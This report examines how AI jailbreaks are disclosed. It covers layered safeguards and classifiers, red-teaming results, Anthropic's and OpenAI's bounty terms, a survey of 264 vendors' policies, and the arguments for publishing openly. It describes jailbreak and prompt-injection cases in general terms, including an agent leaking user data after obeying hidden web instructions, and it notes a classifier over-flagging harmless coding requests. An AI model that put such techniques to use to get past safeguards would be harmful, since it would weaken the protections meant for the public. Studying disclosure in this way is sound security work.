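# Publishing or withholding AI jailbreaks: disclosure norms and the effect of bug bounties

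## Jailbreaks and the disclosure rules of software security

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output the developer (the company that trains and offers the model) meant to block. Academics, hobbyists, contractors and other companies find them. The finder can publish the jailbreak, report it privately to the developer, or report it first and publish later. People who look for flaws in ordinary software have argued over the same choice since the late 1980s, and most of the AI debate's vocabulary and many of its proposed rules come from them.

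### What a jailbreak gets past

Developers use several barriers so that an attacker who beats one still faces another. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described its barriers in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which is called refusal training. Separate AI systems called safety classifiers screen the model's inputs or outputs and block what they flag as dangerous. Other systems review conversations afterwards, and they can be slower and more accurate because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also uses account controls, vetting some customers by hand and lifting the classifiers for those with a legitimate need. According to SC Media, OpenAI may also send a risky prompt to a less capable model,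 and it bans accounts it catches in misuse.

An attacker can beat one of these layers and still face the others. In June 2026, a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the researcher had bypassed only the model's conversational refusals, not the independent classifiers that guard against the worst uses. This definition of "jailbreak" is stricter than the common one and favors Anthropic, but the technical distinction is real.

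Classifiers have made jailbreaking much harder. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by almost a quarter. A later version, which reads question and answer together, runs a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one on whatever the first check flags. It increases computation by about 1%.

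A jailbreak can be narrow or universal. For example, a publisher might offer a chatbot that will discuss any of its detective novels but must never reveal the murderer. The chatbot refuses when a reader asks directly, but it names the murderer when another reader phrases the question in an odd way. The jailbreak is narrow if that phrasing works for only that novel and perhaps one or two others, and universal if it works for all the publisher's detective novels.

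The difference matters because serious misuse tends to take many questions. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to build a CBRN weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that unlocks a single answer is of limited help. When the company invited the public to attack an earlier version of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight test questions. Only four got past them on all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. Such authorized attacks, meant to find a system's weaknesses, are called red teaming. Their results go out of date quickly. The later classifiers held out against universal jailbreaks for 1,700 hours of red teaming, and CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) dates this result to January 2026. The same paper reports that by April, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within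 six hours.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on its uplift as well as its breadth. Uplift is how much further the jailbroken model takes an attacker than the tools already available. If an online encyclopedia lists every murderer's name, even a universal jailbreak of the publisher's chatbot gives its user no uplift. Some jailbreaks are also too slight to reach anything harmful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a jailbreak that unlocks only those requests as minor.

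### How software security arrived at its rules

The software counterpart of a jailbreak is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what a system's security rules forbid. In the early years, software vendors usually preferred to keep such flaws secret and fix them at their own pace, if at all.

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program written by a Cornell graduate student, exploited four vulnerabilities and crippled the network that preceded today's internet. Nobody had the job of responding, and two computer scientists at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, led the effort for 72 hours, according to *Computer Security* in Communications of the ACM. Six days after the outbreak, a government post-mortem called for a central "clearinghouse and repository" where the people running computer sites could report problems and obtain solutions (Castro, *Recommendations from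 the 8 November 1988 Post Mortem of the Virus Propagation*). The two DARPA scientists made a similar proposal, and on 14 November the Computer Emergency Response Team, whose coordinating arm is CERT/CC, opened at Carnegie Mellon University. The founders wanted a place where institutions could safely share what they would not say in public. In the disclosure debate, "clearinghouse" has since come to mean a third party that receives reports, passes them to every affected company and arranges publication.

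Many finders thought this arrangement was far too easy on vendors. On mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993, they practiced full disclosure, which meant publishing a flaw in detail without waiting for the vendor to fix it, sometimes with working attack code. This let system administrators protect themselves and kept vendors from pretending that nothing was wrong. It also helped attackers, and people argued about the practice throughout the 1990s.

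CERT/CC (2000) accepted part of the mailing lists' argument. It wrote that without a responsible route to publication, finders "often feel they have no choice" but to go public to pressure the vendor. From October 2000 CERT/CC would therefore publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required changing a technical standard. It refused to distribute exploits, the code that puts a flaw to use, because in its experience they harmed many more people than they helped. ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) suggested that the change might end a dispute of more than ten years, and quoted a CERT/CC team leader who described the industry as moving away from "polar extremes".

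Under the compromise, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed period. The embargo is the period in which the finder agrees to stay silent.

Who sets the length of the embargo remained a sore point. Project Zero, a team at Google that hunts for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own, reports that its researchers had let vendors choose the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. The team switched to a fixed deadline of 90 days. By July 2025, on the count that Project Zero (2019) keeps up to date, vendors had fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. A lone hobbyist should not expect the same service. Project Zero itself acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others that carry no deadline. (It also reserves the phrase "coordinated vulnerability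 disclosure" for the older practice of letting the vendor pick the date. CERT/CC uses the phrase more widely, and so do most people writing about AI.)

Willis (2021) later announced that if a vendor fixed a flaw by the deadline, Project Zero would withhold the technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install the update. In a trial that began in July 2025, the team also announces each report within about a week of making it, naming the vendor and product but leaving out anything that would help an attacker find the flaw (Willis, 2025).

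Over the same years, more and more vendors set up formal channels for reporting vulnerabilities. A vulnerability disclosure program accepts reports under stated rules but may not pay for them. A bug bounty pays finders whose reports meet its rules. Either may offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue finders or close their accounts if they follow the rules. Some bounties also require finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information, often indefinitely.

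People who report and fix software flaws need a common way to name them and rate their severity. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2016-7613, identifies a flaw so that a vendor, a hospital's IT department and the maker of a scanning tool can be sure they are talking about the same one. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, based on an assessor's answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network and how much damage would follow. An administrator with two hundred patches waiting can start with the flaws that score highest. Jailbreaks had no agreed scale of this kind when Anthropic and several partners began drafting one in June 2026.

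### One software flaw from report to publication

On 30 October 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in macOS Frameworks, part of Apple's Mac operating system. The public list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives the product, the date and a deadline of 28 January 2027. The team's standing rules determine most of what happens next.

The report gives Apple a detailed technical description of a weakness it may not have known about, and starts the countdown to Project Zero's disclosure deadline. Mac users have no added protection yet, and their safety depends on no attacker finding the same flaw in the meantime. Project Zero cannot measure how often attackers do so but believes it happens regularly enough to justify the deadline.

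During the embargo Apple checks the report, writes a patch (a replacement for the faulty code) and tests it, all of which it can do alone. If a flaw affects many companies' products, the finder may prefer to go through CERT/CC, which verifies the report, contacts the vendors and typically sets a 45-day embargo. Where possible, CERT/CC also gets the patch privately to companies that build on the affected code. It assigns a CVE number unless the vendor has the authority to do so, and usually circulates a draft advisory a week or two before publication. This gives the vendors time and a single point of contact, and saves the finder a lot of correspondence. The finder can still publish at any time, because CERT/CC treats the information as the finder's own.

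If Apple releases its patch on 15 December, users who install it that day are immediately safe from that flaw. Users who delay are in one respect worse off than before, because attackers take patches apart to learn what they fixed. The 30-day grace period is meant to give users who delay time to install the patch.

On 14 January, Project Zero makes its file public. Administrators can test whether the patch works and judge how urgently they need it, other researchers can look for similar flaws elsewhere, and the finders get public credit. The CVE record goes into the public list, and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog, adds an entry. Attackers can read the file too, but by then the patch has been out for a month.

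If Apple had not shipped a fix by 28 January, Project Zero would have published the details anyway, unless Apple had committed to releasing one within 14 more days. Project Zero defends this policy by arguing that a typical report describes one flaw in a chain, and that anyone able to build the rest of the chain could probably have built all of it without the report.

### Where jailbreaks strain the sequence

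A programmer can fix a software flaw by replacing the faulty lines of code, but a jailbreak has no discrete patch. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from data rather than from a programmer's logic, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out, and this makes its flaws harder to pin down. The line between what a model answers and what it refuses is an approximation learned from examples, and CNAS holds that some of it will always be exploitable. A developer can still move the line. After researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often than before.

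How long such repairs take is disputed. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness would take weeks to months to fix. Google has declined to run a disclosure program for jailbreaks on the ground that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The quotation comes from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research and have reported jailbreaks or tested models for developers. They disagree with Google and write that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

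The output also varies from run to run. Many software flaws behave the same way each time under the same conditions, so one demonstration can prove that a flaw exists and repeating it can show that the flaw is gone. The same jailbreak prompt may fail several times and then succeed, so Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, ask finders to state how often the unwanted output appears. A successful run may also reveal less than it seems to. In Anthropic's public challenge, the jailbroken answers usually left out details that a model without safeguards gave when asked the same questions.

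Jailbreaks written for one company's model often work on a competitor's, even though the two companies share no code. Software has a similar problem when many products contain the same faulty component, but there a coordinator can ask who uses the component. Longpre and Appel add that developers build these models into other products, often without the public's knowledge, which makes it difficult to list everyone who should be told about a flaw. Many people who find a jailbreak tell only one developer.

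Finally, users of most leading AI models cannot install a fix themselves. According to Willis, a flaw is fixed for a Mac owner only once the update is on the machine. Most leading AI models, however, run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and a repair there covers every customer as soon as the operator switches it on. Until then, customers have no setting they can change to fix the flaw. Customers are also not necessarily the ones in danger, since the person typing the jailbreak is a customer and the victim may never have used the model. The exception is models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) anyone can download. Their users can change or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair the copies already in circulation.

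## What AI developers accept, pay for and allow finders to say

Most large developers run a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure program, but they set these up for flaws in their websites, servers and code, and several of the largest don't accept jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks only if they are universal and extract dangerous biological information, and both require finders to sign an NDA first. Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking, without paying for them or requiring an NDA.

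### Anthropic's three programs

Anthropic runs its programs on HackerOne, which hosts bug bounties for other organizations. One is a security bug bounty for flaws in infrastructure and code, and its terms are close to ordinary coordinated disclosure. In its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic supports finders' right to publish what they discover and asks only that they coordinate the timing. It promises never to restrict them from reporting similar flaws to other companies, and to acknowledge each report within three business days. The weak point is that finders must not tell anyone the flaw exists until Anthropic has sent written confirmation, and Anthropic sets itself no deadline for sending it.

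Anthropic used to give other organizations a 90-day deadline when it found flaws in their software. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened this in November to 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest.

Jailbreaks are out of scope for the security bounty, along with harmful output and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Anthropic asks finders to email it about jailbreaks instead, with enough detail for its staff to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) includes a similar request, with a different email address. In it, Anthropic also asks anyone whose discovery affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. But both documents cover software vulnerabilities and exclude jailbreaks. Someone who emails a jailbreak has signed no NDA,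 but can't be sure that Anthropic's support for publication or its safe harbor applies to them.

The program that pays for jailbreaks has much stricter terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, as it stood in May 2026, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed information about biological threats. (An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000.) Finders must apply and, if accepted, sign an NDA. They then receive free access to a copy of the latest model with its current classifiers, and a set of harmful biology questions that the jailbreak must get the model to answer. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion.

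Participants may tell the public that the program exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to reveal almost anything else, including the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models and the names of other participants. Jailbreaks stay confidential even after Anthropic has resolved them, unless Anthropic agrees otherwise. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and with no further obligation to them.

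In July 2026, Anthropic opened another program, for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It did so after the US government had reportedly forced it to suspend access to the model. The announcement doesn't include terms for payment or publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report terms that are roughly those of the security bounty. Anyone can submit without an NDA, and Anthropic pays nothing. Finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

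A finder who reports a security flaw in Anthropic's login system, or a jailbreak that makes Fable 5 write malware, can expect to be allowed to give a talk about it eventually, but one who joins the paid program with a biology jailbreak may never be allowed to.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and argue that a finder who stays outside the bounties has nowhere to send a CBRN jailbreak safely, which is too strong for biology jailbreaks of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page that was online in January 2026, links to a form through which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak that yields information about biological threats. But Anthropic does not promise on that page to reply or to pay, and it does not explain when a finder may publish. Both the form and the bounty also exclude chemical, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, so someone whose jailbreak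 yields instructions for a chemical weapon can only use the general email address.

### OpenAI's two bounties

OpenAI also separates jailbreaks from other flaws. In March 2026, it opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public, for ways of abusing its products that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). One example is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent (a model that takes actions for a user, such as browsing or sending email) follows them and leaks the user's data. To qualify, the attack must work at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of leaked proprietary information and of ways to evade account bans. Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek.

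OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, with a narrow exception. It may pay, case by case, for a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has a discrete remedy. Many jailbreaks have no such remedy, so they don't qualify. OpenAI also excludes trivial cases, such as a jailbreak that makes the model swear or repeat facts anyone could find with a search engine.

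OpenAI runs a separate bounty for biology that is open only to people it selects. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June. Participants had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five biosafety questions from a fresh chat without setting off moderation. The first to succeed would win $25,000. OpenAI might make smaller awards for partial success, but it did not offer the full prize for a second universal jailbreak, even an entirely different one. The NDA covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications".

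On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing program and doubled the prize to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. Participants still sign an NDA. The July notice no longer mentions being first, so OpenAI may now pay the full prize more than once, though it does not say so. The notice still named GPT-5.6 in late October, but OpenAI had promised to tell participating researchers about later changes in scope, so it may have added newer models without announcing them publicly.

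The two biology bounties are similar in most respects. Each company chooses who may take part, supplies the questions, judges the answers and controls publication. OpenAI's maximum reward is $15,000 higher. Neither company's public terms give a date after which participants may speak freely.

### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in paying for jailbreaks at all. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study, provides the broadest evidence. It compares the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. The USENIX Security conference published it in 2026, but it covers policies only up to August 2025, before OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic's cyber program began.

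The researchers took their list of companies from nine AI product categories kept by Gartner, a market research firm. To find each company's reporting policy, they searched bug bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list security contacts, and the web, then checked the company's own site. They found 168 policies, some of them only an email address with a few lines of text, and recorded which parts each one contained, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor.

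They then focused on the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI flaws and took 422 passages from those policies to sort by theme. Two of the researchers independently sorted the same random sample of 100 passages to check that different readers would understand the categories the same way. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then sorted the rest.

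Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a vulnerability disclosure program that paid nothing, and the remaining 21 gave only a contact address. Forty-eight vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Companies that make AI models did better, with 48% mentioning AI and 8% lacking a channel.

The figures for particular kinds of attack are based on far smaller counts. The researchers counted 11 mentions of jailbreaking, and the vendor accepted it as a reportable flaw in only three (27%). Model extraction, an attack that copies or steals the model, came up ten times, and vendors accepted it nine times (90%). The researchers suggest that vendors accept it so readily because their intellectual property is at stake. Vendors accepted prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that the model reads,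 ten times out of 14 (71%).

The 27% is the share of vendors accepting jailbreaks among the 11 that mention them. The three that accept them are about 1% of all 264 vendors. Even that 1% is uncertain, because a company may accept jailbreaks under general wording that never uses the term, and the researchers could not see the rules of private bounties, such as OpenAI's biology program. With only 11 mentions, one company changing its policy would move the 27% by nine points. But I would not expect a few such changes to close the wide gap between jailbreaking and model extraction.

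Piao and colleagues sort all 264 vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What a finder meets |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | A policy that addresses AI flaws. Nine vendors give detailed guidance, 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, and eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | A reporting channel whose owner has not addressed AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | No channel at all (96 vendors), or an explicit refusal of AI reports (seven vendors) |

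(The 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, although the researchers count only 48 whose policies mention AI. They do not explain the difference.)

A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no AI terms in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's machine. A finder could not have known from the policy that Cursor would take the report.

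Vendors that pay for AI flaws mostly use their existing price lists. The researchers found 33 bounties with public reward information for such flaws. Twenty priced them like any other flaw, nine generally paid more and four paid less. No vendor paid more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional one.

These policies also change often. Tripadvisor was the first vendor in the study to mention AI, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product from its bounty. By August 2025 the researchers had counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors. Seventy percent of the policies' mentions of AI came in 2023 and 2024.

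### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Piao and colleagues place Google, Meta and Microsoft among the nine proactive vendors with detailed guidance, but vendors in this group can still exclude jailbreaks. Google invites reports of model extraction and runs a dedicated program for abuse of its products, yet it declines jailbreaks, partly because it believes they affect only the user's own session. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Meta excludes jailbreaks too, along with complaints about a model's output. Its program, like Google's, focuses on conventional security problems such as stolen company data or access to other people's accounts.

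Microsoft publishes a table that rates the severity of different flaws in AI systems. It revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to change how it evaluates and pays for reports. Its position on jailbreaks is less clear. Piao and colleagues do not identify Microsoft as one of the three vendors that accept jailbreaking, but they quote its definition of a related attack, in which inputs make a model behave in a consistent but highly unexpected way.

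xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now goes by the name SpaceXAI. Its bounty terms put problems with its models out of scope and direct finders to a safety email address.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the channels that Google and xAI offer in place of a disclosure program. They found two at Google, both inside the product. One is the thumbs-down button under an answer, which lets the user label it as unsafe or as a harmful action. The user gets no acknowledgment and can't find out whether anyone has acted on the complaint. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content. Google warns on the form that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken".

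Neither form has a place to explain how the jailbreak works. The finder can flag one bad answer, but Google's engineers would need to know the method that would produce hundreds more. The forms have this limitation regardless of how Google treated any particular complaint.

The test of xAI was a single report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the safety address xAI recommends about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots of several very harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response and never learned whether a person had read the message. One report can't show how xAI treats reports in general, or whether its staff quietly fixed this problem.

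### One jailbreak, three companies

Suppose a finder who belongs to none of these programs discovers a universal jailbreak. It gets detailed answers about biological weapons from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Google's Gemini. The finder wants to get all three models fixed, earn some money and eventually publish. The table lists the main routes, including the coordinator CERT/CC.

| Where to report | Payment | What the finder may publish, and when | May the finder tell the other companies? |
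|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty (application and NDA) | Up to $35,000 | The jailbreak only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Not clearly, without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's public form | None promised | No stated terms | No stated terms |
| OpenAI's bio bounty (application and NDA) | Up to $50,000 | No findings, prompts or answers; no stated end date | Not clearly, because the NDA covers findings |
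| Google's feedback button or legal form | None | No NDA and no agreed date | Yes |
| CERT/CC | None | Typically after 45 days, though the finder keeps the right to publish sooner | Yes, and CERT/CC contacts them too |

The two bounties are worth up to $85,000 together, but the finder may not be able to collect both. If they join OpenAI's program and submit the jailbreak, OpenAI's NDA covers it, so submitting it to Anthropic as well would reveal a covered finding to a competitor. The same problem arises if they submit to Anthropic first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, critics who have read both companies' terms, consider it legally ambiguous whether a participant may tell a second company. The finder can ask for permission, but neither company promises to grant it.

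Google doesn't require an NDA, but a finder who has signed one with Anthropic or OpenAI still can't safely publish the Gemini version of the jailbreak, or perhaps even warn Google about it. Explaining how it works on Gemini would also explain how it works on Claude and GPT-5.6. Google may then have to hear of the problem from a competitor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have agreed to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to disclose how much they use this agreement.

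The finder could avoid this by telling everyone before signing anything. They would fill in Anthropic's form, use Google's legal form for lack of a better channel, and look for an unpaid way to report to OpenAI, which Piao and colleagues list among the vendors with a separate channel for AI reports. This might cost them the prize money, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and does not state in its public terms whether a jailbreak still counts as novel if the same person has already reported it elsewhere.

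The subject of the jailbreak matters as much as the order of the reports. If it unlocked help with hacking instead of biology and worked on Fable 5, the finder could report it to Anthropic's cyber program. They would earn nothing, but they could tell OpenAI and Google the same day and publish once they had agreed a date with Anthropic. OpenAI's bio bounty would be closed to them, and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty would consider the report only under the case-by-case exception. They would use the same Google forms as before.

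The CERT/CC route has been used before. In April 2025, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) publicly described, in general terms, two jailbreaks that worked across the industry. It listed services from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Google and xAI as affected by one of them. A finder who took this route would need only one report to reach several companies and would not have to sign an NDA with any of them, but would give up any bounty that depended on keeping the jailbreak confidential.

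One of those jailbreaks may still work. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an automated Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports a researcher's claim that Anthropic had marked it as resolved but that the same prompts later worked against Claude. The researcher also complains that Anthropic did not answer follow-up messages. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, and it may be wrong. The researcher was free to complain in public, but a participant in Anthropic's paid bounty who noticed the same thing would need the company's permission to describe the jailbreak, because the NDA also covers resolved jailbreaks.

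## The case for publishing jailbreaks openly

Someone who finds a jailbreak and has signed no agreement can post it online, and several groups defend doing so. Hobbyists want the public to see what the models will do, and a share in the data that companies collect from volunteers. Academics publish attacks because their colleagues expect to be able to repeat experiments. Some organizers of jailbreaking competitions release everything the participants submit. All of them borrow from the full-disclosure movement in software, whose purpose, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), was "to force defender action".

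### Four levels of detail

People who argue about "publishing a jailbreak" often mean different things by it. A reader who gets past the safeguard on the publisher's chatbot that must never name a murderer could publish any of four things.

| What the finder publishes | In the chatbot example | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
| That a jailbreak exists | "I got it to name the murderer" | A warning, which they must take on trust |
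| Its general class | The kind of odd phrasing that worked | A place to look for similar weaknesses |
| The working prompt | The exact question | A way to check the claim, or to repeat the attack |
| The harmful output | The murderer's name | The secret itself, without needing the chatbot |

Many researchers describe the general technique but withhold the exact prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, names the broad classes of framing that worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its author withheld the exact prompts, judging that they would help attackers and add little for researchers, but offers them to researchers on request.

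MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, chose a similar cutoff. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tried known jailbreaks on eight models with downloadable weights and found that the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They publish an overall grade for each model, and averages across all eight for each type of harm and each class of attack. They withhold the prompts, the code and the names of the specific attacks. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can inspect these under controlled conditions.

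A finder can also give different readers different levels of detail. Thal (2026), in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, describes how the bug bounty program 0DIN does this. Its weekly public dataset lists the type of flaw, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. A separate, vetted subset contains the triggering prompts and the answers they produced.

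The second level, describing a class of jailbreak without giving a prompt, may not stay much safer than the third, because software can now do some of the work it used to leave to attackers. *Paper2Skill* (2026) presents a system that turns the methods in published jailbreak papers into reusable attacks for testing models, and acknowledges that this could make it easier for criminals to run the same attacks in batches.

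### Pliny the Liberator and BT6

The most prominent open publisher of jailbreaks is the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who also posted the apparent Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026. He keeps a public collection of his prompts and belongs to BT6, a group of 28 hackers. He and another member, John V, explained their views in *Jailbreaking AGI*, a Latent Space podcast interview from December 2025.

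Much of the interview concerns the eight-question public challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025. Pliny says he had beaten about four questions when a fault in the website let him reach the end by resubmitting an old answer. He reported the fault publicly. Anthropic fixed it, announced that nobody had won yet, and sent him back to the first question.

Pliny then asked what he would gain by starting again, and whether Anthropic would release the data it was "farming from the community for free". Anthropic added a cash prize, but Pliny did not compete for it because he had said he would take part only if the data became public. According to him, Anthropic never released the data.

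His reasons had little to do with money. He thinks such a contest is valuable mainly because other people can learn from the attempts. He argued that no company employs enough researchers to explore everything a model might do, so "many hands make light work". He also thinks volunteers have a claim on what they produce: "the people deserve to view the fruits of their collective labors".

But he immediately added that the release "can be on delay", and that he would not object to keeping a dataset from a "direct enemy". This demand is much milder than his reputation suggests. Anthropic could apparently have met it by promising to publish the attempts once it had dealt with them, an arrangement much like coordinated disclosure.

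BT6 is also less strict about openness than its slogans suggest. Latent Space says the group has no interest in work whose data it can't open-source, but John V said, "We're open source up until we can't be." By his account, companies sometimes offer BT6 early access to a new model under a contract that forbids its members to talk about what they find. If the group pushes for open data and the company threatens to withdraw the offer, BT6 takes the access.

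### Whether competitions release their data

Pliny did get what he wanted from HackAPrompt, a series of competitions run by the training company Learn Prompting. After the first one, in 2023, Learn Prompting released an anonymized dataset of the more than 600,000 submissions. HackAPrompt 2.0 opened in May 2025 with OpenAI as a sponsor and over $100,000 in prizes. Pliny put his name to one part of it on the sole condition that the organizers release that part's data.

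The organizers did release data from Pliny's track. In June 2026, HackAPrompt's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, listed 16,900 rows from that track, last updated in July 2025. The only other dataset there was the one from 2023. The page had nothing from the track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, which had a $50,000 prize pool. The organizers may not have promised to release that track's data. The launch notice, *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* (Yanni, 2025), listed prizes and speakers but did not mention releasing data. The organizers may also have shared the weapons data privately or posted it elsewhere.

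Other competitions have dealt with prompt injection (hidden instructions) instead of jailbreaks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) released its platform, its code, every submission and details of the defenses. It notes that one comparable competition released no dataset, and that another released only some of the attacks its organizers classed as lower-quality.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition that published only some of its attacks. Its organizers selected 2,679 successful attacks and published everything else needed to run the tests, plus a sample of the attacks that worked on models with downloadable weights. Participating companies received the complete data on their own models and on the downloadable ones, and the British and American government institutes that test AI received all of it. Outside researchers can ask the organizers to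 run the full set of tests for them. This gives the data to most of the people who could fix the models. It would not satisfy Pliny, because the volunteers who wrote the attacks can't see most of what the others wrote.

### The arguments for openness

Advocates of open publication rely on five separate arguments, and these do not all justify the same level of detail.

**Safeguard failures should be public.** Developers advertise their safeguards, and customers and regulators can't judge the claims if failures stay private. Opponents can accept this and still object that the prompts don't need to be published, since MLCommons has published evidence of failures without printing any prompts. Advocates can reply that a developer can easily dispute a failure that nobody else can reproduce. Anthropic, for example, disputed how much Pliny's Fable 5 jailbreak had got past. Readers of the MLCommons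 results have to trust attacks they can't see, and Maple and colleagues mention only one outside check on the attack code, a review by one of the consortium's own members. Giving independent auditors access to the prompts would address most of this concern, but hobbyists who doubt a company's claims still couldn't test them.

**Every defender can learn from published jailbreaks.** When jailbreaks aren't published, a developer learns mainly from attacks on its own models, and a small company with no bounty program may learn almost nothing. John V says that several AI security startups build their products with material copied from BASI, an online jailbreaking community of about 40,000 people.

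Maple and colleagues object that developers can train a model on public prompts, which raises its test scores without making it more robust. Pliny's experience supports them. He says Anthropic had trained heavily against one of his published prompts before the February 2025 challenge, but that he still made progress with a modified version. This is a good reason to keep benchmark prompts secret, but a weaker reason to keep every prompt secret, because blocking a known attack still stops people who can only copy it.

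**Secrecy protects reputations.** Pliny grants that locking down a model in areas such as CBRN weapons is good engineering and helps with "PR and enterprise clients", but he thinks it has little to do with real-world safety. BT6's side complained in the same interview that companies want the group to be "their little dirty secret". Anthropic's paid bounty gives this suspicion some support, because it keeps even resolved jailbreaks confidential.

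That rule has an innocent explanation. Jailbreaks rarely have a clean fix, so an old one may help an attacker find the next. Companies also publish some embarrassing results themselves, as Anthropic did after its public challenge, but a company that controls publication can choose which failures to admit. For related reasons, the wider security profession has mostly given up relying on secrecy. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) says that secrecy is hard to maintain, gives people a false sense of security and conflicts with the openness that science needs.

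**Users have a right to know and control the tools they use.** Pliny sees jailbreaking as a matter of freedom of information and speech. He expects people to increasingly think with the help of AI models, so that limits on a model also limit its user. He also believes that models are less capable and less creative with guardrails, and that most users would prefer looser ones. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 is an example of how guardrails can hinder legitimate use, since it flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

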